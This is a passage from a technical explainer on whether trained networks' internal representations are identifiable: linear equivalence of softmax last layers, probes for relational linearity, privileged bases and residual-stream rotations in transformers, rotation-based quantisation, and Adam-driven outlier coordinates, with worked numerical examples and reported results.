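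Reizinger and colleagues also trained networks to classify the objects in several disentanglement data sets, then tried to predict other factors from the networks' representations with a linear map. For object size in Shapes3D, the correlation between predicted and true values was 0.99 using a convolutional network's representation and 0.21 using the raw pixels. For position in dSprites, the raw pixels already gave 0.92, so the network's 0.99 is weaker evidence of what training contributed. On ImageNet photographs, linear classifiers predicted most of the human-annotated properties better than chance from the representations of two standard networks. Some properties, such as whether a picture was unusually dark or bright, could also be predicted from untrained networks or from the pixels.

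These experiments test only part of the theorem. They can show that a factor is close to a linear function of a 512-coordinate representation, but not the theorem's stronger claim that the whole representation is a linear function of the factors. Testing that claim would require a record of every factor, which nobody has for photographs. The assumption about how examples cluster around their class is equally difficult to verify because it concerns the same unrecorded factors.

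Even where the theorem applies, a linear map may mix the factors across all coordinates. The theorem would therefore justify claiming that some direction in the representation encodes position, but not that a particular coordinate, such as coordinate 17, does.

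## What training to predict fixes in the last layer and before it

The class-label theorem of Reizinger and colleagues needs assumptions about how hidden factors generate the data. Much of its algebra works without those assumptions if we only want to compare two trained networks. Roeder and colleagues used that algebra to compare networks within a family of models that includes image classifiers and language models such as GPT-2 and GPT-3.

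### The softmax model

A language model reads a text x and assigns a probability to every token y (a word or part of a word) that could come next. Its last layer computes an embedding f(x), which is a vector of m numbers. The model also has an unembedding g(y) for every token, a vector of the same length. The product f(x)·g(y) is the logit of y, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

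p(y | x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x)·g(y′)),

where the sum runs over all tokens y′. Image classifiers have the same form, with classes in place of tokens and the rows of the final weight matrix as unembeddings. If the final layer also adds a constant for each class, we can append a 1 to every embedding and the constant to the unembedding.

Adding the same vector c to every unembedding adds f(x)·c to every logit, which leaves the probabilities unchanged. The predictions therefore depend on the unembeddings only through their differences. We can pick any output y₀ as a reference and write d(y) = g(y) − g(y₀).

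### The theorem and its proof

Suppose two models, (f, g) and (f′, g′), have the same number of dimensions m and give the same probability to every output for every input. Suppose also that the first model meets the diversity condition, which requires the embeddings f(x) to span all m dimensions and the differences d(y) to span them too. Then there is an invertible matrix A such that, for every input and output,

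f(x) = A f′(x) and d(y) = A⁻ᵀ d′(y),

where A⁻ᵀ is the inverse of the transpose of A. This is the form given by Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*. Roeder and his co-authors originally required diverse unembeddings in both models. The two models need not share an architecture below the last layer.

The proof has four steps:

1. **Take the ratio of two probabilities.** The sum in the softmax cancels, which leaves p(y | x) / p(y₀ | x) = exp(f(x)·d(y)).
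2. **Take the logarithm.** Both models give the same ratio, so f(x)·d(y) = f′(x)·d′(y).
3. **Stack the differences.** Choose m outputs whose vectors d(y) are linearly independent, and make these vectors the columns of a matrix L. Let L′ contain the vectors d′(y) for the same outputs. Then Lᵀf(x) = L′ᵀf′(x).
4. **Invert.** Since L is invertible, f(x) = L⁻ᵀL′ᵀf′(x), so A = L⁻ᵀL′ᵀ.

L and L′ contain only unembeddings, so A is the same for every input. A is invertible because the vectors f(x) span all m dimensions, which would be impossible if A had lower rank. Substituting f(x) = A f′(x) into the equation in step 2 gives the relation between the unembeddings.

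Conversely, if the network is flexible enough to compute the new embeddings, any invertible A preserves the predictions, because it cancels as shown earlier for two linear layers. The transformations of a diverse last layer that leave the predictions unchanged are therefore exactly the invertible linear maps.

### An example in two dimensions

The two models in the table have two dimensions and three possible outputs, a, b and c.

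| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding of the input | (1, 2) | (2, 1) |
| Unembedding of a | (1, 0) | (0.5, 0) |
| Unembedding of b | (0, 1) | (0, 2) |
| Unembedding of c | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Logits | 1, 2, 0 | 1, 2, 0 |
| Probabilities | 0.24, 0.67, 0.09 | 0.24, 0.67, 0.09 |

With c as the reference, L is the identity matrix and L′ has 0.5 and 2 on its diagonal. A therefore halves the first coordinate and doubles the second, which takes (2, 1) to (1, 2).

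Infinitely many matrices take (2, 1) to (1, 2), so we learn little from a single input. The theorem is informative because one matrix has to work for all inputs. If Model 1 embeds a second input at (3, 1), its logits are 3, 1 and 0. The only vector that gives these logits in Model 2 is (6, 0.5), and A takes it to (3, 1).

The second coordinate of the first input is the larger one in Model 1 and the smaller one in Model 2. A researcher who ranked coordinates by size would therefore draw opposite conclusions from two models that always give the same outputs.

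### When the diversity condition fails

A model needs at least m + 1 outputs to get m independent differences. GPT-2 has more than enough, with about 50,000 tokens and at most 1,600 dimensions, but many image classifiers have too few. ResNet-50, for example, has 2,048 coordinates in its last hidden layer, but the 1,000 classes of ImageNet give at most 999 independent differences, so more than half of that layer's dimensions have no effect on the predictions.

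The representations can then differ by more than a linear map. If we remove output b from Model 1, the only difference left is (1, 0), so the second coordinate of the embedding no longer affects any probability. That coordinate could be 2 for every input in one network and a complicated function of the input in another. No linear map would relate the two representations, even though the predictions are identical.

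Having enough outputs is necessary but not sufficient, because the unembeddings of 50,000 tokens could still lie in a smaller subspace. Roeder and his co-authors consider the condition mild, since randomly initialised weights are linearly independent with probability 1. This argument is weak for trained weights, because training could push them towards a subspace, so it is better to check. Nelson and colleagues show that the differences between unembeddings span the space exactly when the unembeddings have positive variance in every direction, and anyone with the weights can compute these variances. If some are positive but tiny, A exists but may stretch those directions enormously.

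### Whether a final normalisation layer narrows the family

Many language models normalise the last vector before multiplying it by the unembeddings. The Llama models use RMSNorm, which divides a vector by the root mean square of its coordinates and then multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain. The theorem holds with or without this step, but normalisation might rule out some of the maps that the theorem allows.

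If we read the representation after the division step and before the gain, every vector has the same length, √m. A linear map between two such models must preserve the length of every representation that occurs, and if these point in enough different directions, only a rotation can do this. Suppose Model 1 embeds two inputs at (1, 2) and (2, 1), which have the same length. If Model 2 doubled the first coordinate and halved the second, it would embed them at (2, 1) and (4, 0.5). The division step could not produce both of these vectors, because their lengths are about 2.2 and 4.0.

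After the gain, stretches are possible again, because the gain stretches the representations along the coordinates and can differ between models. The narrowing also depends on how varied the representations are. Each input puts one constraint on a symmetric matrix with m(m + 1)/2 free entries, so a model with 768 dimensions needs at least 295,296 suitably different inputs. Ordinary text easily supplies that many, but inputs whose representations lie close to a smaller subspace hardly constrain stretches in the remaining directions.

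Reizinger and colleagues find a similar narrowing in their theorem about real factors. If the class weight vectors have length 1, the network recovers the factors up to a rotation and an overall scale. Without any normalisation, it recovers them only up to a linear map.

### Agreement between models

Reizinger and colleagues also point out that the theorem of Roeder and colleagues relates learned representations to one another, not to the factors behind the data, so it concerns statistical rather than structural identifiability. Suppose every picture of a boat in a training set contains water. Two classifiers' representations could match perfectly, up to a linear map, while both classifiers relied on the water. Roeder and colleagues warn that retraining on biased data may reproduce the same bias in the representation each time.

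### The GPT-2 test

Separately trained models almost never make identical predictions, so Roeder and his co-authors tested how close models come to the result after finite training. They measured similarity with canonical correlation analysis (CCA), which gives a mean correlation of 1 when two representations are linearly related.

Their first test was designed to meet the theorem's assumptions. The data were points in a plane, divided into 18 classes, and the learned representation was two-dimensional. A network of the same architecture generated the labels, so a perfect fit was possible. The mean correlation between two newly trained networks rose to its maximum after about 4,000 training steps. In a second test, networks learned to match the top and bottom patches of small photographs. The networks' representations became more similar up to a linear transformation as the training data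 increased and as the number of hidden units grew from 64 to 8,192.

The best-known test used the four released sizes of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. Roeder and his co-authors ran about 2,000 sentences through each model and recorded the representations at the last layer and three earlier ones. They reduced each representation to its 16, 64, 256 or 768 directions of greatest variance, applied CCA to every pair of models, and averaged the results. As the researchers had expected, the last layers were more strongly correlated across models than the earlier layers.

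This fits the theorem but does not test it directly, because the four models make different predictions and their last layers range in width from 768 to 1,600 coordinates. An invertible matrix cannot relate vectors with different numbers of coordinates, so explaining similarity across model sizes requires a more general theorem.

### Models of different dimension

Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2024) prove such a theorem in *All or None*. It drops both the diversity condition and the requirement of equal dimensions by comparing only the parts of the vectors that affect the predictions.

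Let F be the space spanned by the embeddings and G the space spanned by the differences d(y), and let P_F and P_G be the perpendicular projections onto them. Two subspaces follow from the product P_F P_G:

- V_f contains every vector that P_F P_G can produce.
- V_g contains every vector perpendicular to all those that P_F P_G sends to zero.

Every logit difference f(x)·d(y) stays the same if we replace f(x) with its projection onto V_f and d(y) with its projection onto V_g. We call these projections the visible parts. V_f and V_g have the same dimension, which Marconato and colleagues call the effective complexity of the model.

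The theorem applies to any two models, even if their representations have different dimensions. The models make the same predictions if and only if they have the same effective complexity and a matching pair of invertible linear maps relates their visible parts. Effective complexity is therefore a property of the predictions, equal to the rank of the table of logit differences for all inputs and outputs.

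A third model embeds the first input at (1, 2, s), where s can be any function of the input, such as the number of letters in a text. Its unembeddings are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 0). It makes the same predictions as Model 1 and also has an effective complexity of 2. If s is the number of letters, a probe (a simple classifier trained to read a property from a representation) could recover the text's length from the third coordinate, although Model 1 might have no trace of it. The predictions alone therefore do not support the claim that a model represents text length.

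### Properties that all or none of the equivalent models share

Researchers often report linear patterns in language models. For example, the difference between the unembeddings of "easy" and "easiest" may be parallel to the difference between those of "lucky" and "luckiest". Marconato and colleagues show that the visible parts of these differences are parallel exactly when, for some nonzero number β and every text s,

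log [p(easy | s) / p(easiest | s)] = β · log [p(lucky | s) / p(luckiest | s)].

This equation contains only probabilities, so it holds for every model with the same predictions or for none of them. The complete vectors, however, can be parallel in one of these models and not in another. Suppose two differences are (1, 0) and (2, 0), which are parallel. A three-dimensional model whose embeddings always have 0 as their third coordinate could replace them with (1, 0, 0) and (2, 0, 5), which are not parallel, without changing the predictions.

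The paper's main example is relational linearity. Take a text s and a query q, such as "Is the text written in English?", and write sq for the text followed by the query. A model represents the query linearly if there are a matrix R and a vector r such that, for every text s,

f(sq) = R f(s) + r,

at least in the directions that matter for the answers of interest. An observer could then work out how the model would answer the query from the embedding of the text alone.

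In the diverse case, a short calculation shows why equivalent models share this property. If a second model has embeddings f′(x) = B f(x), then

f′(sq) = B f(sq) = B R f(s) + B r = (B R B⁻¹) f′(s) + B r.

The second model also represents the query linearly, with the matrix BRB⁻¹ in place of R. The entries of the matrix are therefore not identifiable, but its eigenvalues are the same in both models. Without diversity, the result still holds if the relation involves only the visible parts of the vectors. Under the same conditions, if a linear probe on f(s) can reproduce one model's answers to the query, every equivalent model has such a probe.

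None of this explains why language models have linear properties. The definitions allow even meaningless strings to have the same parallel structure. Marconato and colleagues suggest that the patterns researchers find probably reflect regularities in human writing.

The result is also hard to apply to two real models. Both must use the same vocabulary and give the same probabilities, and Nielsen and colleagues point out that a small difference in predictions can accompany a large nonlinear difference in representations. One assumption behind equal predictions is that any token might follow any text. Nelson and colleagues consider this trivial for language models. Marconato and colleagues are more doubtful, because some sequences have probability zero in real text, whereas a softmax gives every sequence a positive probability. Their doubt seems justified, because if a token never follows a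 certain text, the training loss keeps falling as that token's logit goes to minus infinity, so there may be no best set of finite weights for different training runs to reach.

### A test of relational linearity

In *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models*, Valer, Gresele and colleagues (2026) tested relational linearity in the language models Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. They used four sets of sentences, with queries about tense, truthfulness, language and subjectivity.

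For each sentence, they recorded the model's representation of the sentence alone. They then prompted the model with the query and recorded the probabilities of a few possible answers, such as "past", "present" and "future". They trained a linear probe to predict these probabilities from the representation of the sentence. They scored the probe by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of its predictions from the model's probabilities, which is 0 for a perfect match.

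On the tense sentences, the divergence for the last layer was about 0.02 for Llama and 0.23 for Gemma. If a model were certain of one answer, probes with these divergences would give that answer probabilities of about 0.98 and 0.79. Across the four data sets, the evidence for linearity was strongest for tense and truthfulness. For language and subjectivity, it was weaker or depended on the model. Rewording the query had varied effects.

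The gap between Llama and Gemma shows that we should not expect every capable language model to have the same linear properties. It does not contradict *All or None*, because the two models make different predictions and have different vocabularies.

A good score also doesn't show whether the model's answers are correct. Llama often failed to recognise subjective statements, yet a probe on its middle layers could approximately reproduce its wrong answers. A model that gave the same answer to every sentence would get a good score, because the probe could predict that answer without using the sentence. Valer and colleagues therefore also measured how much the answers varied.

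Probes for surface features worked best in early layers, and those for more abstract properties in the middle layers. The theorems above rely on the linear step from the last layer to the logits, so they do not cover these layers.

### Earlier layers

The nonlinear layers that follow an intermediate representation could, in principle, undo any invertible nonlinear change to it. Nelson and colleagues obtain a result for intermediate representations by limiting how much the later layers distort distances.

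Let f be the part of the network that computes the intermediate representation, and g the part that turns it into the output. (Here g is a whole stack of layers instead of the unembeddings.) Suppose g changes small distances by a factor of at most 1 + L in either direction. If training determines the network's output uniquely, then it determines the intermediate representation up to a rotation, a shift and an error of at most

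ε = c √(2L + L²) Δ,

where Δ is the diameter of the representation space and c depends only on its number of dimensions. If L = 0, the later layers preserve distances exactly and the error disappears.

The proof connects two trained networks through their common output. If we run the first network's later layers forwards from its representation, and then the second network's later layers backwards, we get the second network's representation. Each of these two steps changes distances by a factor of at most 1 + L, so together they change distances by a factor of at most (1 + L)². By a known theorem in geometry, a map that nearly preserves distances is close to one that preserves them exactly, and a map that preserves them exactly can only rotate, reflect and shift.

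The error bound is very loose. The constant c is about 2.5 in one dimension and 18.8 in three. For a three-dimensional representation, ε is as large as the whole representation space once L reaches about 0.0014, so the guarantee is almost useless unless the later layers preserve distances to within about 0.14%.

The other assumptions are also demanding. The later layers must be smooth and invertible, which excludes ordinary ReLU layers. The representations must fill a convex region, so that every point on the line between two of them is also a possible representation. Texts are discrete, so their representations are separate points, and a language model can satisfy the convexity assumption only approximately.

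The proof assumes two networks with identical outputs. Nelson and colleagues apply it to GPT models by treating the last layer as the output, but training fixes that layer only up to an invertible linear map. Any stretch in this map could carry over to the earlier layers. Using logits centred to sum to zero as the output would avoid this problem. The unembedding matrix would then count as one of the later layers, so it would also have to nearly preserve distances.

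The theorem's qualitative prediction may be useful even where its bound is not. Nelson and colleagues tested the prediction on pairs of autoencoders trained on images of handwritten digits. The decoders used an activation function that multiplies negative inputs by a number α between 0 and 1, and they could not distort distances by more than a factor of 1/α³, which is about 1.37 for α = 0.9. The representations of pairs with less distortion aligned better after a rotation, as the theorem suggests.

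### Alignment errors in trained models

The alignment errors given earlier for Pythia-160M and ResNet-18 come from a comparison of four pairs of models. The table adds the results for ICA and for two pairs of masked autoencoders, networks trained to fill in hidden parts of their input. The models in one of these two pairs differ in size. All errors are again fractions of the diameter of the representation space.

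| Pair | Permutation | Rotation with scaling | Linear map | ICA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 0.219 | 0.150 | 0.131 | 0.202 |
| Masked autoencoders, first pair | 0.197 | 0.109 | 0.036 | 0.145 |
| Masked autoencoders, second pair | 0.218 | 0.104 | 0.048 | 0.175 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.382 | 0.206 | 0.175 | 0.312 |

The Pythia pair tests the linear theorem for the last layer, and the other three pairs test the theorem for earlier layers. Nelson and colleagues call the linear alignment of GPT-type models excellent. That seems generous, since the best linear map still leaves an error of 13% of the diameter, whereas the linear theorem predicts no error for models with identical predictions. The diameter also depends on the two most distant points, so a few extreme representations can make every error in a table row look small.

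For the masked autoencoders, a linear map removes about two thirds of the error left after rotation in the first pair and more than half in the second. Much of the difference between these models is therefore a stretch or shear. A claim that depends on distances or angles would be riskier here than if the models differed only by a rotation, as in the theorem.

Computing the best rotation requires matched representations from both models. ICA does not, and it achieves 25% to 59% of the improvement that rotation makes over permutation.

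### Checking the distortion condition in a large model

Nelson and colleagues support the distortion condition by citing earlier work suggesting that common training techniques push networks towards preserving small distances. That work makes the condition more plausible, but does not show that any particular network meets it to within a fraction of a percent.

A direct test would use the Jacobian, the matrix that describes how small changes in the representation change the output. Its largest and smallest singular values give the greatest stretch and shrinkage at one point. Between two layers of Llama-3.1-8B, which have 4,096 coordinates per token, the Jacobian for a single token has almost 17 million entries. Later layers also combine information from different tokens, so a full test would have to treat the representations of the whole text as one longer vector.

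The condition must hold at every point of the representation space, but a researcher can compute the Jacobian at only a sample of points. One large distortion in the sample would show that L is large, but a sample without one would not prove that L is small. For an intermediate layer of a large model, comparing separately trained copies therefore gives better evidence about retraining than the theorem does.

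## When a single coordinate or neuron carries meaning

A statement about a single coordinate needs a privileged basis, meaning a coordinate system that the architecture or training singles out. The architecture singles out the axes when some operation acts on each coordinate separately and later weights cannot compensate for a rotation. Training can single them out even where the architecture does not. In a transformer, the architecture singles out the axes in some layers but not others, so a researcher has to check each layer separately.

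### Why a ReLU layer has special axes

Suppose a layer with two neurons applies ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero, to the vector (1, −1). The result is (1, 0), and rotating it 45 degrees counterclockwise gives (0.71, 0.71). If the rotation comes first, (1, −1) becomes (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged. Swapping the order of the rotation and ReLU therefore changes the output.

Later weights cannot correct for this difference. The original layer maps (1, −1) to (1, 0) and (0, −2) to (0, 0), so the rest of the network can tell these inputs apart. With the turn first, they become (1.41, 0) and (1.41, −1.41), and ReLU maps both to (1.41, 0), so later layers can no longer distinguish them.

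The exceptions are the reorderings and positive rescalings described earlier. These change only a neuron's index and scale, so a claim about what activates the neuron can hold for every equivalent network. A retrained network may still learn different neurons.

A privileged axis need not have a single meaning. A neuron might compute ReLU(c + d), where c is large for pictures of cats and d is large for pictures of cars. Rotating the layer before the ReLU would change the network's function, so the neuron's axis is privileged, but the neuron responds to two unrelated things. Researchers use sparse autoencoders partly to separate such mixtures.

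### Rotating the residual stream

A transformer's attention layers move information between tokens, and its feed-forward layers process each token with a set of neurons. Both multiply the residual stream by one matrix to read from it, then multiply their result by another before adding it back. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) point out in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* that we can transform the stream and change all these matrices to match without changing the function the model computes. Van Nierop (2024) compares this freedom, in *Transformer models are gauge invariant*, to gauge invariance in particle physics, where the mathematical description of a system contains a redundancy.

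Suppose the stream holds (3, 4) for some token. A neuron with input weights (1, 2) computes 1 × 3 + 2 × 4 = 11, which ReLU leaves unchanged. The layer then adds 11 × (0, 0.1) to the stream, which gives (3, 5.1).

We now rotate the stream so that (3, 4) becomes (5, 0). The reading weights become (2.2, 0.4) and the writing weights (0.08, 0.06). The neuron still gets 5 × 2.2 = 11. The layer adds (0.88, 0.66), which gives (5.88, 0.66), the rotated version of (3, 5.1). If we also rotate the embeddings that start the stream and the unembeddings that read it at the end, the model gives the same output for every text. The neuron's own coordinate does not change, because the rotation cancels before the ReLU.

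### Gains, mean subtraction and position encoding

Normalisation layers limit this freedom. As at the last layer, the division step in RMSNorm rules out stretches but allows rotations. Ashkboos, Mohtashami and colleagues (2024), in *QuaRot*, write this as

RMSNorm(X) = RMSNorm(XQᵀ)Q,

where each row of X is the vector for one token and Q is a rotation. Rotating, normalising and rotating back has the same effect as normalising alone.

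The equation leaves out the learned gains applied after the division. Suppose the gains are (2, 0.5) and the next layer's weights are (1, 2). The stream (3, 4) becomes (0.85, 1.13) after the division, and the layer computes 0.85 × 2 × 1 + 1.13 × 0.5 × 2 = 2.83. If we rotate the stream to (5, 0) and the weights to (2.2, 0.4) but leave the gains in place, the stream becomes (1.41, 0) after the division, and the layer computes 1.41 × 2 × 2.2 = 6.22 instead of 2.83.

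The solution is to fold the gains into the weights before rotating. We multiply each weight by its gain, which turns (1, 2) into (2, 1), and set the gains to 1. The rotation then takes the weights to (2, −1), and the layer computes 1.41 × 2 = 2.83, as before. For a matrix W of reading weights and a vector α of gains, Ashkboos and colleagues replace W with Qᵀ diag(α) W.

LayerNorm, an older form of normalisation, also subtracts the mean of the coordinates. This turns (3, 4) into (−0.5, 0.5), but it turns the rotated vector (5, 0) into (2.5, −2.5), which is five times as long. Mean subtraction is linear, however, so we can build it into the embeddings and the matrices that write to the stream. The stream then always has mean zero, and only the RMSNorm step remains. Even before this change, mean subtraction treats all coordinates alike, because it singles out the direction (1, 1, …, 1) and none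 of the axes.

The table extends the analysis to the parts of an attention head.

| Place in the transformer | Operation that could fix the axes | Rotations that keep the function |
|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward neurons | ReLU or a similar function on each coordinate | Only those that reorder the neurons |
| Residual stream | Gains and mean subtraction | All, after folding |
| Values in an attention head | None | All, separately in each head |
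| Queries and keys without position encoding | None | All, if both rotate together |
| Queries and keys with rotary position encoding | Turns of coordinate pairs by an angle that depends on position | In general, only turns within the pairs |

### Rotations in compressed models

Engineers use the residual stream's symmetry in quantisation, which stores numbers with fewer bits to save memory and time. Four bits allow only 16 levels, so one very large coordinate forces wide gaps between levels, and the small coordinates lose detail. Rotating the vector spreads the large value across the coordinates. For example, if the vector (20, 1, −1, 0) is stored using 15 evenly spaced levels from −20 to 20, the gap is about 2.9, so 1 and −1 both round to 0. A Hadamard matrix, whose entries all have the same size, can rotate the vector to (10, 9, 11, 10). The levels then need to run only from −11 to 11,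 which makes the gap about 1.6.

QuaRot folds a randomised Hadamard rotation into the weights of a trained model before quantising it. The rotation by itself leaves the model's outputs unchanged apart from tiny numerical errors. Ashkboos and colleagues report that a 4-bit version of Llama-2-70B kept 99% of the original model's accuracy on tasks given without examples, and that its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose by at most 0.47.

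In the exceptions, QuaRot has to apply rotations while the model runs. It rotates the feed-forward neurons with an extra operation after their nonlinear function, which it undoes in the next matrix. It also has to rotate queries and keys because of rotary position encoding.

All these rotations preserve the full-precision model's function, but coarse rounding breaks this symmetry because it acts on each coordinate separately, so some rotations work better than others. *DFRot* (2024) finds that randomised Hadamard rotations beat ordinary random rotations mainly on rare tokens with extremely large activations. It refines the rotation to suit these tokens, which lowered the perplexity of a 4-bit LLaMA3-70B by 0.98. *OffQ* (2026) reports that activations still vary too widely after the usual rotations, and uses a specialised rotation that turns outliers into shared offsets, which the quantiser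 can store separately.

### Outlier coordinates

Tim Dettmers found that certain coordinates in large transformers take values up to 20 times larger than any other coordinate. This is unexpected if the function leaves the residual stream's axes arbitrary, because a large component should then normally spread over many coordinates. Elhage and colleagues looked for the cause in a model with 200 million parameters and 1,280 residual coordinates. In a typical layer, between 20 and 60 coordinates exceeded 6 in absolute value somewhere in a large batch of text.

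To avoid depending on that threshold, they used kurtosis, the measure of heavy tails from linear ICA. For one token with coordinates x₁, …, x_d and average x̄, it is

mean[(xᵢ − x̄)⁴] / (mean[(xᵢ − x̄)²])².

A Gaussian distribution has a kurtosis of 3 (the excess kurtosis mentioned earlier subtracts this 3). If a model represents its features along random directions, the coordinates of each token's vector should look like draws from a Gaussian, so their kurtosis should be about 3. If one coordinate has a value of 20 and the other 1,279 are Gaussian with variance 1, the kurtosis rises to about 74.

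The kurtosis of the model's activations was far above 3, the value for a normal distribution. When Elhage and colleagues applied a random rotation to the activations, the kurtosis fell almost exactly to 3, so the heavy tails were specific to the original coordinate axes.

They then tested two possible causes:

- **Layer normalisation.** They replaced LayerNorm with a version that has no mean subtraction and a single gain for all coordinates. The model performed equally well, and its tails were at least as heavy.
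- **Floating-point precision.** Computers lose precision when they add numbers of very different sizes, so keeping large and small features in separate coordinates might help. But randomly rotating the trained model changed its loss by a tiny amount, much less than retraining from a new random start did.

Rounding could still have mattered during training, so Elhage and colleagues also trained models with fixed random rotations between the residual stream and the layers. These models learned as well as the original, and their residual streams had a kurtosis of almost exactly 3. The heavy tails reappeared in the coordinates the layers used for computation when all layers shared one rotation, but only small tails remained when each layer had its own. The outliers seem to arise when many layers work in the same coordinates.

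This left the Adam optimiser, the algorithm that updated the weights, as the strongest operation they knew of that depends on the axes. They called this conclusion provisional because they had not trained a model without Adam and could not rule out an unknown cause.

### Why Adam depends on the axes

Plain gradient descent moves the weights a fixed multiple of the gradient g, so θ becomes θ − ηg, where η is the step size. Adam keeps two running averages for each weight, m of the gradient and v of the squared gradient. After correcting both for their starting values, it makes the update

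θ ← θ − η m / (√v + ε),

where the division applies to each coordinate separately and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero.

Suppose the first gradient is (3, 4) and η is 0.1. Gradient descent takes the step (−0.3, −0.4). At Adam's first update, the corrected averages are the gradient and its square, so the step is (−0.1, −0.1).

In rotated coordinates, the same gradient is (5, 0). Gradient descent takes the step (−0.5, 0), which becomes (−0.3, −0.4) when we rotate back. Adam takes the step (−0.1, 0), which becomes (−0.06, −0.08). Adam therefore moves in a different direction than it did in the original coordinates, although the loss and the starting point are the same.

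Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, traces Adam's dependence on the basis to its squaring of each gradient coordinate. Squaring and then rotating generally gives a different result from rotating and then squaring. Reordering the coordinates or flipping their signs doesn't cause this problem, because Adam's updates are reordered or flipped in the same way.

Singh also tested the effect in attention heads. Rotating a head's query and key matrices together leaves its attention scores unchanged, so two copies of a network can start with different weights but compute the same function. Singh trained two such copies of a small transformer on addition modulo 47, using the same data in the same order. Singh also trained a second pair, which differed only by a perturbation of one part in ten million, to measure how much numerical noise alone would make the copies diverge.

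With Adam, the rotated twins' outputs diverged at the first step, differing by about 10,000 times as much as the noise pair's. By the end of training, the relative distance between the products of their query and key matrices was 56%. The rotation alone does not change these products, so the twins had learned different functions. Twins trained with gradient descent, or with a variant of Adam that uses one scaling factor for all weights, differed only about as much as the noise pair. A rotation that preserves a trained model's outputs can therefore change what the model learns if training continues.

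Adam also benefits from the standard axes. *Adam Exploits ℓ∞-geometry of Loss Landscape via Coordinate-wise Adaptivity* (2024) reports that GPT-2 with 125 million parameters trained significantly worse when a rotation mixed its parameters. According to *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* (2024), rotating all parameters together does more harm than rotating each layer's parameters separately. *How do simple rotations affect the implicit bias of Adam?* (DePavia, Charisopoulos and Willett, 2025) found, in a simpler setting, that even a small rotation of the data could reverse Adam's advantage over gradient descent. These results are consistent with the rotated models of Elhage and colleagues, which learned normally, because those models rotated the activations passing between layers and did not mix the stored weights with one another.

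Dependence on the axes does not explain why a few coordinates become so large. *Leveraging Second-Order Curvature for Efficient Learned Image Compression* (2026) proposes a mechanism based on the squared inner products between all pairs of inputs, which add up to a fixed total. One part of this total grows when a few coordinates are much larger than the rest, and the other part grows when different coordinates are correlated. A rotation can shift the total from one part to the other. The paper argues that Adam is poor at building up the correlated part, so the excess goes into large coordinates, whereas an optimiser that works in rotated coordinates spreads it out. The split is a mathematical identity, but the claim about Adam needs experiments to support it.

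### Training without Adam

A replication on TinyStories, a set of synthetic children's stories, included the experiment that Elhage and colleagues had not run. It compared the same 12-million-parameter language model trained once with Adam and once with stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with momentum, which treats all directions alike. The excess kurtosis rose above 100 with Adam and stayed near 0 with SGD, although SGD needed about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss. This is good evidence that changing the optimiser removes the outliers in that model, but a result from one small model is not enough to show that Adam is the only cause.

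Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024) ran a broader comparison with a 130-million-parameter GPT-2 model in *From Attention to Activation*. They also designed OrthoAdam, which rotates each gradient at random, applies Adam's scaling and rotates the step back. Most of their runs used a modified softmax that lets an attention head attend to no tokens. The SGD runs lasted eight times as long as the others.

| Optimiser | Gains in RMSNorm | Attention softmax | Kurtosis | Perplexity |
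|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | One shared | Modified | 140.0 | 26.6 |
| RMSProp | One shared | Modified | 70.5 | 27.4 |
| SGD with momentum | One shared | Modified | 5.0 | 25.3 |
| SGD without momentum | One shared | Modified | 3.2 | 33.4 |
| OrthoAdam | One shared | Modified | 3.0 | 26.8 |
| OrthoAdam | One per coordinate | Modified | 380.9 | 26.7 |
| OrthoAdam | One shared | Ordinary | 323.0 | 27.3 |

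The first five rows support the Adam explanation. Like Adam, RMSProp scales each weight separately and produces outliers. OrthoAdam keeps Adam's speed and nearly the same perplexity, but its kurtosis is that of a Gaussian. In a model with 1.4 billion parameters, OrthoAdam and the modified softmax together lowered the kurtosis from 352 to 3.0 for all tokens after the first.

The last two rows show that the optimiser is only part of the explanation. Outliers return when each coordinate has its own gain, even though OrthoAdam doesn't scale the weights along the original axes. They also return with the ordinary softmax, mostly on the first token. In separate runs without the modified softmax, kurtosis under OrthoAdam was 446 on the first token and 20 on the rest.

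Elhage and colleagues showed that outliers can appear without separate gains, and *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Neural Network Training* (2024) also found them with every type of normalisation it compared. Neither result rules out that gains can produce outliers when the optimiser has no preferred axes, and Kaul and colleagues' results suggest that they can.

### What the outliers do

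Kaul and colleagues suspect that the outlier coordinates are by-products of the optimiser and don't correspond to any meaningful feature, because the same coordinates are large for every input. In *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks*, Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026) report persistently large coordinates in Qwen3, GPT-OSS and DeepSeek-V3. They agree that these coordinates carry no information about particular inputs, but propose that models use them to control the size of the other coordinates.

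The mechanism relies on RMSNorm. If 99 coordinates have size 1 and another has size 30, the root mean square is about 3.2. Dividing by it shrinks the ordinary coordinates to 0.32 and the outlier to 9.5. The outlier is still large, but its learned gain can be very small. Qiu and colleagues report a gain of 0.006 for one such coordinate, compared with an average of 1. That gain would reduce the outlier in this example to about 0.06.

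They tested the idea by training models with 2 billion parameters. Replacing normalisation with a function that acts on each coordinate alone cut the largest activation from about 6,000 to 73, but the loss rose from 1.964 to 2.216. Limiting activations to 100 made training fail, while a limit of 1,000 raised the loss by 0.006. When a learned gate did the rescaling instead, the largest activation fell from 2,800 to 430 and the loss improved slightly, from 1.957 to 1.951.

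These results show that deleting outliers as noise is risky, but they do not refute the Adam explanation. A large component in any direction would increase the root mean square, so the need for rescaling does not explain why the component lies along an axis. Having a separate gain for each coordinate may explain this, since a single gain can suppress the component only if it occupies a single coordinate. That would also fit the finding that outliers returned under OrthoAdam when each coordinate had its own gain.

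An outlier coordinate has a special axis, but it is a poor candidate for a feature such as "the text is in French" because its value hardly depends on the text.

### Privilege tied to the predicted token

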